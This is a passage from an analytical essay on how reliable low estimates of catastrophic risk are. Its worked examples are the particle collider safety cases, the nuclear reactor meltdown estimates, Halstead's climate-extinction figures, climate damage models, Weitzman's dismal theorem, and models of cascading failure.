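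None of these figures comes from safety reports, and they measure very different things. Someone who counts rounding errors as flaws will get a high P(¬A), but should then use a very low P(X | ¬A), because a rounding error rarely turns a safe experiment into a deadly one. The formula goes wrong if P(¬A) covers every kind of mistake and P(X | ¬A) covers only the disastrous kind. The retraction rate is the better guide here because it covers mistakes serious enough to get a paper retracted.

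### The collider safety case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that a particle collision could create a black hole, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same matter. The usual argument for safety is that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

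A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, used around 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. The risk of disaster from an error in the analysis would then exceed the reported risk unless the chance of disaster, given an error, was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

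The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use this example to show that experts can miss a significant flaw in an important safety case. The conclusion also held despite the flaw, which is slight evidence that P(X | ¬A) is low for arguments of this kind.

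In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano produced a sturdier safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. They started from several theories which all imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. They then considered what would happen if those theories were wrong and black holes were stable. Any made by cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, so those from a collider could threaten it only if they quickly lost their electric charge. A black hole that could not evaporate probably could not lose its charge either. Finally, they considered the case where it could, and found that a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

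Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But if there were also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared mistake that ruined all three, the chance of all three failing would be about 1 in 100,000, and adding more arguments vulnerable to the same mistake would not reduce it. The argument from old stars probably adds the most, because it relies on observations of stars and doesn't assume that black holes evaporate.

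Ord and colleagues still wanted more work before anyone relied on the report. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth then had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster if it was unsound had to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume so without a substantive argument. A physicist might well reply that 0.15 per cent is generous, since the old stars would still exist even if a paper about them contained a mistake. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this cannot settle a disagreement about risks of one in a million.

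### A test on nuclear reactors

Ord and colleagues recommend checking a method against any smaller and more common disasters that it also makes predictions about. Nuclear reactors allow such a check, because no core had yet melted in an American commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type when engineers first estimated how often meltdowns would happen.

Some early estimates were crude. According to Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, General Electric claimed in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It got this figure by multiplying the failure rates of three major subsystems, each of which it expected to fail only once in a hundred years. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also known as WASH-1400, was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute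 of Technology and a team of about 60 people spent three years on it. They combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial failure and trace its possible consequences.

They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, for a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. They admitted that they could not prove they had considered every path to an accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Reactors of this type had then run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratories, that record ruled out only rates above about 3 in 200, or 300 times the predicted rate.

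The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised the figure, but it had also dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, which lowered it. They were certain that the factor-of-five margin of error was too small, though they could not say by how much.

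Lewis and colleagues' best example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when a single rod fails 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If 1 in 100 single-rod failures is accompanied by the failure of the other two, the answer is one in a million. Rasmussen's team multiplied the two answers, took the square root and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They accepted the better rule that the study had started from, which was to weight each model's answer by the probability that the model is right. Ord and colleagues' formula, published 30 years later, applies the same rule to the possibilities that an argument is sound or unsound. With equal weights, the rule gives 1 in 2 million for the rods, five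 hundred times the study's figure. Getting one in a billion would require being 99.9 per cent sure that the rods fail independently. With so little data, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the basic method was sound, and better at ranking the paths to an accident than at estimating the total risk. They complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to small leaks and human error, which the study had ranked as important. The NRC (1979) responded in January that it did not regard the study's figures for overall risk as reliable, as Raju recounts. Ten weeks later, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a cooling malfunction and human error, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

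That is the only core-damage accident in a later NRC tally of American water-cooled reactors, which covers about 3,840 reactor-years. Raju counted accidents at commercial reactors of all types worldwide through 2012. The table compares both records with the 1975 estimate.

| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 0.2 |
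| World, three Fukushima reactors counted as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 0.8 |
| World, three Fukushima reactors counted separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 0.8 |

The American rate is about five times the prediction, but one accident is weak evidence. If the 1975 estimate were exactly right, there would still have been a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident. The worldwide record is harder to attribute to chance. At the predicted rate, the chance of six or more accidents is about 1 in 7,000. At the top of the study's range, an accident rate of 1 in 4,000, that chance is about 19 per cent.

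The world comparison is not entirely fair, though, because Rasmussen's team analysed only two American reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred similar ones. Chernobyl and the two French reactors on Raju's list had quite different designs. The NRC objects that pooled figures treat all plants as identical and unchanging, even though estimates for American plants alone differ more than tenfold and owners have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. Because real accidents are few, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near-accidents, mainly at Western plants, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They found a large improvement since Three Mile Island and a recent rate close to the engineering models' estimates.

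But people can always find a reason to exclude an accident after it happens. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that people in other countries often respond, "we don't build our reactors that way". Three of the accidents on Raju's list happened at Fukushima, in water-cooled reactors of an American type.

The 1975 estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of up to ten, and may have been about right for American ones. This is rather good for a first attempt at predicting something that had not happened. The study's error bars were less accurate. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the consultancy Science Applications, Inc., defended the study's results as pessimistic but still found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

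Much lower estimates are harder to defend. Manufacturers have put the core-damage rate of newer designs at between 1 in 10 million and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. Raju uses the 13 backup generators at Fukushima to show how such estimates can go wrong. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion, but the tsunami disabled 12 at once.

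Raju also calculates that, given the accident record, the probability that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million is about 4 in a trillion trillion. It stays negligible when Raju allows for improving safety, but the calculation assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early ones. With that limit, a rate of 1 in 10 million today would mean a rate of no more than 1 in 200,000 at the start, which the accidents practically exclude. The record is strong evidence against such low figures for the reactors that produced it, and much weaker evidence about new designs. Raju warns against taking the exact numbers literally, and the formula explains why. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the old record is a poor guide to new reactors, nobody can be more than about 99.9 per cent sure of a conclusion that depends on it. (Raju's list also dates Three Mile Island to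 1977, two years early, which is a flaw of the harmless kind.)

### What to believe if the argument fails

The main objection to the formula is that P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. Suppose the report's estimate is one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If P(X | ¬A) is 1 in 100, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000. If it is one in a million, the total is about 2 in a billion. Two readers who agree about the report and its reliability can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of about 5,000.

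Readers of the same report can reach different estimates because P(X | ¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is roughly what each would have believed without the report. The formula therefore cannot replace an estimate of one in a billion with a better number. It does show that an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound can lower a probability by at most a factor of about 1,000. To reach one in a billion through that argument, a reader must already have thought the risk no higher than about one in a million. Reactor engineers follow a rough version of this rule. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the models might have left something out.

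Some critics think the argument proves too much, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils because neither choice has a plausible way to cause a disaster. Before applying it to a disputed hazard, people have to agree on which mechanisms are plausible.

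The limit is tighter for claims about societies, where theories are less reliable than in physics. Suppose a simple chain puts the risk of extinction from some cause at 1 in 100,000, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chain omits an important path. The estimate holds only if the risk given such an omission is well below 1 in 10,000, which cannot be shown from the chain itself. Very low estimates, such as Halstead's for climate change, therefore need separate support for the claim that omitted paths add little risk.

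A complex model in which no run ends in collapse may also be wrong. It may be less likely than a simple one to omit an important path, but it has more steps where a mistake can occur, and outsiders find it harder to check. Lewis and colleagues called the *Reactor Safety Study* "inscrutable" and found it very difficult to follow any calculation through the report, so even expert reviewers struggled to find its errors.

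## What climate damage models leave out

Climate change is a good case for studying how much an omitted path can matter, because researchers have modelled some of its effects in great detail and others hardly at all. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023) is the fullest attempt to apply the simple approach from start to finish. In more than 400 pages, it works from emissions to warming, then to damage, and then to the risk of extinction.

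### From emissions to extinction

Current policy once seemed likely to lead to about 4°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures. By 2022, when Halstead made his estimates, clean technology had advanced, governments had adopted stronger policies, and scientists better understood how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He took 2.7°C as the most likely warming on current policy, and put the chance of 4°C at around 5 per cent and the chance of 6°C at well below 1 per cent. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* gave a similar figure of 2.8°C for warming on current policies.

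Halstead estimates the damage from 4°C of warming at about 5 per cent of global economic output. This loss is relative to a future without climate change, in which people would probably be much richer than they are today. If income per person would otherwise quadruple by 2100, a 5 per cent loss leaves it at 3.8 times today's level.

None of this comes near extinction, so he looked separately for ways heat alone could kill everyone. He made three calculations, each covering all future time.

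| Assumed cause of extinction | Chance of emitting enough carbon | Chance of the disaster, given those emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway heating that makes the planet uninhabitable | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| A sudden break-up of low clouds, which adds 8°C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

Several of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Halstead took the 1 in 10 from a researcher whose estimate he thought too high. Burning all recoverable fossil fuels would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 parts per million, and in the models he reviewed, runaway heating needs at least 3,000. He also doubts that 10°C of warming would kill everyone. His best guess is that civilisation would survive the loss of the clouds, though "greatly diminished". He concluded that he could not get the direct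 risk above 1 in 100,000. Halstead did some of the climate research for Ord's book, but Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times higher. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, but only the next century.

The results are so small mainly because of the emissions column, which comes from Halstead's own rough model of whether people will ever burn all that carbon. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that this model is badly wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning all the carbon if it is. The chance of burning it all then rises from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 80,000, and the risk of runaway heating rises sixfold, to about 1 in 800,000. That risk is still tiny, so his conclusion about direct extinction holds even with a fair amount of doubt about the model.

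Halstead is less convincing on the chance that climate science has missed something. He admits that he doesn't know how to quantify this risk, and suggests that it may be largely offset by the chance that the world might enter an ice age if people emitted no carbon. But the two dangers differ, because he also cites simulations in which no ice age begins for 50,000 years if carbon dioxide stays above 300 parts per million, which would leave people plenty of time to respond.

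### Adding up the sectors

The 5 per cent figure for damage comes from "bottom-up" models, in which economists estimate the harm to each part of the economy and add up the results. Halstead most trusts a 2019 model by Jun'ya Takakura and colleagues. It covers river and coastal flooding, farming, undernourishment, deaths from heat, the costs of heating and cooling buildings and of protecting workers' health, and the capacity of hydroelectric and thermal power stations. The researchers calculated most of the effects year by year on a half-degree grid, then combined the results into 17 regions. They also put a money value on lives lost, based on what people would pay to avoid the risk. Halstead gives the total damage at 4.4°C as 6 per cent of output in one place and 8 per cent in another.

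Halstead compares this with five other bottom-up models, whose totals for 4°C range from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. The lowest comes from a 2018 study by Tom Kompas and colleagues. None of the six models includes tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, or indirect effects, such as war. Takakura and colleagues acknowledged leaving out conflict, crime and catastrophes. Halstead agrees that the totals are very likely too low, but finds it hard to see how any plausible correction could raise them close to the level of a global catastrophe.

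Economists have tried to fill some of these gaps. Simon Dietz and colleagues estimated in 2021 that tipping points raise the cost of emitting an extra tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25 per cent, and said this was probably too low. They also count a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the system of currents that carries heat north, as a net economic benefit. Halstead finds this implausible, because a collapse would probably weaken the monsoons that farmers in Asia and West Africa depend on.

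In 2015, Francis Dennig and colleagues corrected a different omission, with a much larger effect. Most models assume that everyone in a region earns the average income there, which hides the poor people whom a small loss would hurt most. Dennig and colleagues kept a standard model's estimate of the total damage in each region, but they divided the population by income and changed the assumption about who suffered the damage. Representing the poor separately lowered the warming allowed under the best policy from 3.3°C to 2°C.

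### Inferring damage from past weather

A "top-down" study does not have to list every effect of warming. In 2015, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared each country's economic output in hot years with its output in cooler ones, and used the relationship to project the effect of future warming. Such data should capture whatever heat does to an economy within a year or so, including knock-on effects between sectors that a bottom-up model would miss. Their central estimate was that about 4°C of warming would reduce output by 23 per cent in 2100. They put the chance of a 60 per cent loss at 5 per cent, but output rose in 30 per cent of their simulations.

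This method also extends a curve well beyond its data. Between 1950 and 2010, the global average temperature never changed by more than 0.3°C from one year to the next. Individual countries saw bigger swings, but a single hot year is quite different from a permanently hotter climate. People have decades to adapt to slow warming, so the method may exaggerate the damage. It may also understate the damage, because a single hot year does not cause the sea level rise that lasting warming does.

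Estimates of climate damage depend heavily on whether a hot year reduces a country's level of output or its growth rate. If heat costs a country 1 per cent of its output for one year and the economy then recovers, the loss stays small. If heat instead lowers annual growth from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent for 80 years, the country ends up about 21 per cent poorer than it would have been. Halstead describes Burke and colleagues' evidence on which of these happens as equivocal. In 2021, Richard Newell and colleagues tested many versions of such models and found losses of only 1 to 3 per cent, with enormous uncertainty about which version was right.

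The most prominent recent estimate was much higher, with a projected loss of 62 per cent of world output by 2100. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), based it on four decades of data from some 1,600 regions and published it in *Nature* in April 2024. A network of central banks and financial supervisors then used the paper to update its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

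Other researchers found that economic data from one country, Uzbekistan, for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the results. Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that the projected loss fell to 23 per cent without Uzbekistan. Kotz and colleagues told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. They issued a revised analysis, but *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, so they retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They still maintain that the damage by mid-century will be substantial and will exceed the cost of cutting emissions, and they said they would submit a new version.

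The table shows how far the estimates differ. They do not all assume the same warming, though most are for about 4°C.

| Study | Method | Loss of world output by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and colleagues (2021) | Past weather | 1 to 3 per cent |
| Kompas and colleagues (2018) | Adding up sectors | About 2 per cent |
| Takakura and colleagues (2019) | Adding up sectors | 6 to 8 per cent |
| Burke and colleagues (2015) | Past weather | 23 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of 60 per cent |
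| Kotz and colleagues (2024), retracted | Past weather | 62 per cent, or 23 per cent without Uzbekistan |

The two figures of 23 per cent do not independently confirm each other, because both extend the effects of past weather into a much hotter future and so could share the same error. Flaws in these models can also exaggerate damage. In the retracted paper, a few years of data from one country made the global loss look almost three times as large.

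If incomes would otherwise quadruple, even a 62 per cent loss would leave the average person about 50 per cent richer than today. Defenders of the models emphasise this, and it does count against the idea that ordinary economic damage adds up to a collapse. But modellers assume the quadrupling at the start. In most of these models, climate change cannot alter the underlying rate of growth, so they could hardly have projected an end to growth.

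### Small shocks and missing links

The model used by Takakura and colleagues does not include war. Critics of the damage models argue that a model that excludes war and mass migration cannot put an upper limit on their probability, and that if these are the main ways in which a society would collapse, it cannot put one on the probability of collapse either. This argument seems right, but it gives no reason to think that collapse is likely, and the more careful critics do not claim that it does.

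Defenders of the models reply that any cascade from climate change to war would presumably begin with ruined harvests, flooded cities or lower incomes, all of which the models cover. The models show fairly small effects, so the added pressure towards war should be small too. Bad housing regulation may also reduce output by several per cent, and few people expect it to start a nuclear war. They argue that a critic who thinks a figure of 5 per cent is too low by a factor of twenty should be able to name the missing effect.

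This reply is stronger than critics tend to allow, because it gives a reason to expect the omitted effects to be small. But it assumes that a small average global loss means small shocks everywhere. In Burke and colleagues' projection, the average loss of 23 per cent includes losses of around 90 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. The reply also assumes that small shocks have small consequences. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* offers a counterexample: when a ship blocked the Suez Canal, the ripple effects seem to have been far larger than the initial effect. The world economy absorbed them, however, so the example shows that links can amplify a shock but not that they can do so without limit.

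The critics' answer is that the shocks may look small *because* the links are missing. Suppose that the direct damage is 5 per cent of output, and that every loss causes a further loss through unrest, trade restrictions or delayed repairs. If each further loss is a fraction *f* of the one before, the total is

5 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = 5 / (1 − *f*) per cent, as long as *f* is below 1.

The total is 10 per cent when *f* is 0.5, 25 per cent when *f* is 0.8, and 50 per cent when *f* is 0.9. If *f* reaches 1, the losses keep growing until something outside the formula stops them. A model without links in effect sets *f* to zero, so its small total cannot be evidence that *f* is small.

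The formula is also awkward for the critics, because *f* has to be 0.9 to turn a 5 per cent loss into a 50 per cent one. If *f* were usually that high, ordinary recessions and bad harvests would regularly have turned into disasters, and most of them did not. Top-down studies offer another rough check on *f*, because their data include whatever knock-on losses followed hot years in the past. If such losses explained the whole gap between 5 per cent and Burke and colleagues' 23 per cent, *f* would be about 0.8, but the choice between growth and level effects could explain the gap equally well.

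The critics' argument therefore depends on *f* rising with the size of the shock, which is quite plausible. A government that can rebuild after one flood may not manage after three floods and a failed harvest. The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" explored such combinations. But nobody can measure *f* for shocks larger than any on record. The damage models are good evidence about direct costs at moderate warming, but much weaker evidence about the chance of collapse.

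### The route through war

Halstead thinks war is the most important indirect danger of climate change, and he built a separate model of it, although he found essentially no literature on many of the numbers he needed. In the chain he considers most plausible, climate change damages farming, which leads to civil conflict and then to war. A war between major powers would then make an existential catastrophe more likely, mostly through AI, biological weapons or some unforeseen technology.

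He assumed that all the risk comes from conflict between India and Pakistan or between India and China. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and a disputed border, and about 40 per cent of their workers are in farming. His best guess for the whole route was about 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate was 1 in 1,000.

In the pessimistic version, Halstead supposes that climate change is responsible for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict accounts for 20 per cent of the risk of war between them. Climate change is then responsible for about a fifteenth of the risk of war. He also supposes that conflict between the two countries accounts for 30 per cent of the biological risk from great-power war, so climate change causes a fifteenth of 30 per cent, or 2 per cent, of that biological risk. If great-power war added one percentage point to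 the chance of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity, climate change's effect on war between India and Pakistan would account for 0.02 points of that, or a 1 in 5,000 chance.

Halstead values numbers here partly because, as in the laboratory dispute, they show where people disagree. He also thinks they help in choosing between problems, since people who refuse to quantify still judge what matters most but leave those judgements vague. However, he warns that a number can anchor readers even when it comes from a poor model.

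Halstead's model does make disagreements easy to find, including over the paths he set to zero. In August 2022, forecasters on the Metaculus website gave a 16 per cent chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, and a 25 per cent chance of one between the United States and Russia before 2050. Halstead argues that climate change has little to do with the causes of either, such as the status of Taiwan. That is reasonable, but even a small effect could change his result. Suppose these two rivalries add one percentage point to existential risk, and climate change is responsible for a hundredth of that. The omitted paths then add 1 in 10,000, which is ten times his best guess for the route as a whole.

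Another disagreement is about how much poorer India would be at 4°C. Takakura and colleagues' model implies a loss of 8 per cent of income per person, and Burke and colleagues' implies 80 per cent. Halstead prefers the lower figure, though he could imagine it being wrong by a factor of two to four. He adds that even if 4°C cost 40 per cent of output, its 5 per cent probability would make the expected cost only 2 per cent, so climate change would be a small factor in causing war. But this figure averages a 5 per cent chance of a 40 per cent loss with a 95 per cent chance of a much smaller one, and a country that has lost 40 per cent of its income may behave very differently from one that has lost 2 per cent. Using the average to judge the risk of war leaves out the cases in which the loss might be large enough to cause one.

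His two estimates also differ by a factor of 100, and the best guess gives the pessimistic one very little weight. A reader who gives the pessimistic estimate a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the best guess a 90 per cent chance, should put the overall risk at about 1 in 9,000, which is eleven times the number people usually quote from the report. This risk is still low compared with the figures that Halstead and Ord accept for AI or engineered pandemics, so it might not change anyone's priorities.

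### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman took the same problem with averages further in 2009, arguing that the very worst outcomes could dominate a cost-benefit calculation however unlikely they were. His argument rests on the usual assumption in economics that a loss hurts more when people are already poor. In one common version, economists measure hardship as 1 divided by consumption, so it doubles each time consumption halves.

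Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that climate change halves consumption, that each further halving is 0.6 times as likely as the one before, and that hardship doubles with each halving. The first halving contributes 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to expected hardship, the second 0.006 × 4 = 0.024, and the third 0.0036 × 8 = 0.0288. Each contribution is 1.2 times the previous one, so the sum grows without limit. If each further halving were only 0.4 times as likely as the one before, the contributions would shrink and add up to 0.1. Under a bell curve, the probabilities fall faster and faster, so the sum is always finite.

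Weitzman showed that when people have only limited data about how the climate behaves, their uncertainty has a fat tail of the first kind. Expected losses are then infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the risk. He called this the "dismal theorem".

The infinity comes from treating consumption close to zero as infinitely bad. People die long before their consumption has halved ten times, so the sum needs a limit, and choosing one amounts to judging how bad extinction is. In the first example, the answer then depends heavily on the limit. Expected hardship is about 0.5 if the sum stops after ten halvings and 3.7 if it stops after twenty. In the second example, it is about 0.1 either way. With a fat enough tail, the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on an assumption about the worst case, for which there is the least evidence.

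Halstead replies that warming above 4.4°C now looks much less likely. Economists used to have to guess the damage it would do, because the chance of reaching it was substantial, and he thinks their guesses were arbitrary. He now puts that chance below 1 per cent, given likely trends in policy, and plenty of studies cover the effects of less warming.

For practical purposes, this is a good reply. If every probability in the first example is ten times lower, expected hardship with a limit of ten halvings also falls tenfold, to about 0.05. The reply does not refute the theorem, because a tenth of an infinite sum is still infinite. Whether the sum is finite depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. The limited supply of fossil fuels helps a little here because it caps emissions, though Halstead gives a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C of warming if people burn all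 of it.

Losses can have a fat tail even without extreme temperatures. Consumption could also collapse at 3°C if societies responded badly enough. A lower warming forecast reduces the initial shock but does not show how much the missing links would amplify it. If less warming cut the direct damage from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, an *f* of 0.9 would still turn it into a loss of 20 per cent.

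## How complex-systems analysis supports a claim

The amplification factor *f* stands in for the links between food, trade, finance and politics, which the damage models leave out. Complex-systems analysts study those links directly. They look for events that could start a failure, routes by which it could spread, and places where someone could stop it. They usually produce a map of pathways and weak points, sometimes a threshold beyond which a failure would reinforce itself, and seldom a probability.

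### What goes into the analysis

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes the final damage much larger than the direct impact, as when one hazard sets off another. A latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. Burning the fossil fuels that are easiest to reach creates one, because survivors of a collapse might need them to rebuild industry.

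Some researchers treat exposure as part of vulnerability, because the two are hard to separate on a global scale. An airline network, for example, is a vulnerability that also exposes people to diseases that began far away. Others keep exposure separate and add a further factor, people's responses, which can make things worse.

Researchers often draw the links as a causal loop diagram. An arrow with a plus sign means that a change in one thing pushes another in the same direction, and a minus sign means the opposite direction. Suppose a drought raises the price of wheat. Governments restrict exports, which usually raises the price further, so this loop reinforces the shock. Farmers elsewhere plant more wheat, which lowers the price, so this loop dampens it. The arrows show the direction of each effect but not its size, so nobody can tell from the diagram whether the price will settle or keep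 rising.

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture a threshold as the ridge between two valleys, with the world as a ball in one of them. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge into the other valley, which could represent a global collapse. They call this picture vastly oversimplified and say their framework is not a complete causal model. In their view, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone agree on how likely each one is.

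Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Taken literally, this means that removing any one of the three removes the risk, but nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula works better as a checklist. Liu and colleagues argue that extinction does not require a disaster that kills everyone directly. It could also come through a "boring apocalypse", a slow or indirect route through events that might look unremarkable in isolation. They worry that a government might pay for one technical fix and think it had solved the problem while other routes to extinction remained.

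Almost any problem can meet a checklist this broad. In the discussion of *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Halstead listed mispriced water, immigration restrictions, bad monetary policy and the drug war among problems with effects at least as large as those of climate change. He argued that if climate change adds noticeably to existential risk through cascades, so do all of these, and the world would be so fragile that humanity could hardly have reached its present level of technology. Futerman agreed that they could all contribute to systemic risk. This position is consistent, but analysts then need a way to tell large contributions from trivial ones, which a list of links does not provide.

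### Why connected systems might become fragile

Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable to very large shocks because its systems are more connected and less diverse, and because people depend on technology that no individual fully understands. They illustrate the effect of connection with a borrowed thought experiment in which 100 ladders leaning against a wall are tied together. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

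Manheim models dependence with the same calculation that Klotz used for laboratory escapes. If a system needs all its components and they fail independently, its chance of failing is 1 minus the chance that they all work.

A farm that needs ten inputs, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, has a 9.6 per cent chance of losing at least one. With 100 inputs the chance is 63 per cent. If every input has an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance for 100 inputs falls to about 1 per cent. The risk therefore depends on whether the backups are independent, and people may not find out until something breaks. Carmakers thought they had several suppliers of metallic paint until the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut the one factory that made the pigment for all those suppliers.

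From cases like this, Manheim develops the "fragile world hypothesis". If technology keeps advancing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. Manheim lists three assumptions and says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps giving up robustness for efficiency.
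- Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap.
- Fragility stays hard to spot, so that some failures come as a surprise.

A collapse also requires that people cannot go back to simpler technology and that failures either spread or share a cause. Failures must also be rare, because frequent ones would stop people from building systems too complex to repair. Manheim accepts that moderate spending on reliability could therefore make the eventual failure worse.

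Manheim deserves credit for stating conditions that would refute the hypothesis. But the evidence for it consists of examples, and nobody has measured whether fragility is rising in any critical system. The hypothesis also gives no date, only the word "indefinitely". Halstead points out that deaths from weather disasters have fallen greatly over the past century, which suggests that societies are becoming more resilient. This is good evidence about ordinary shocks but weaker evidence about very large ones, because systems that steady one another against small shocks but can all fail together would also produce a long record of falling deaths.

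### A small cascade model

A toy model shows why the amount of connection alone does not determine how far a failure spreads. Suppose 100 firms form a ring and each depends on the firm on either side. A firm fails when at least half of its neighbours have failed. If one firm fails, each of the two beside it has lost one neighbour out of two, so both fail. The same then happens to the next firm on each side, and so on until all 100 have failed. Two firms fail in each round until the last, as in the earlier formula when *f* is 1.

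If each firm instead has four neighbours, the nearest two on each side, and the threshold stays at half, one firm's failure removes only a quarter of each neighbour's support, and the failure stops there. But if two adjacent firms fail, the next firm along has lost two of its four neighbours, so it fails too, and the failures spread around the whole ring, as before. Any two failures within four places of each other are enough to cause this. If two firms fail at random, the chance that they are that close is about 8 per cent.

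| Neighbours per firm | Share of neighbours whose failure brings a firm down | Firms that fail at the start | Firms that fail in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 51 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 per cent | 2, side by side | 100 |
| 4 | 25 per cent | 1 | 100 |

This system becomes far more dangerous as it goes from no links to two, then safer as it goes from two to four. Manheim notes that simple lines and rings are especially prone to failure, and that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. Greater interconnection in the world is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect larger disasters.

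The model shows that a small shock can bring down a whole system. Whether this would happen in a real economy depends on numbers that are very hard to get. In the model, raising the threshold from 50 to 51 per cent reduces the loss from every firm to one. A real factory's threshold depends on its stocks, its cash and how quickly it can find another supplier, and its managers may not know what it is. The model also leaves out repair, whereas real firms reopen and governments rescue some of them.

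### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known application to climate change. It gives four reasons to take the risk of a global catastrophe seriously. Climate change played a part in the collapse of earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could strain many systems at once until they fail together. It could also leave humanity unable to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

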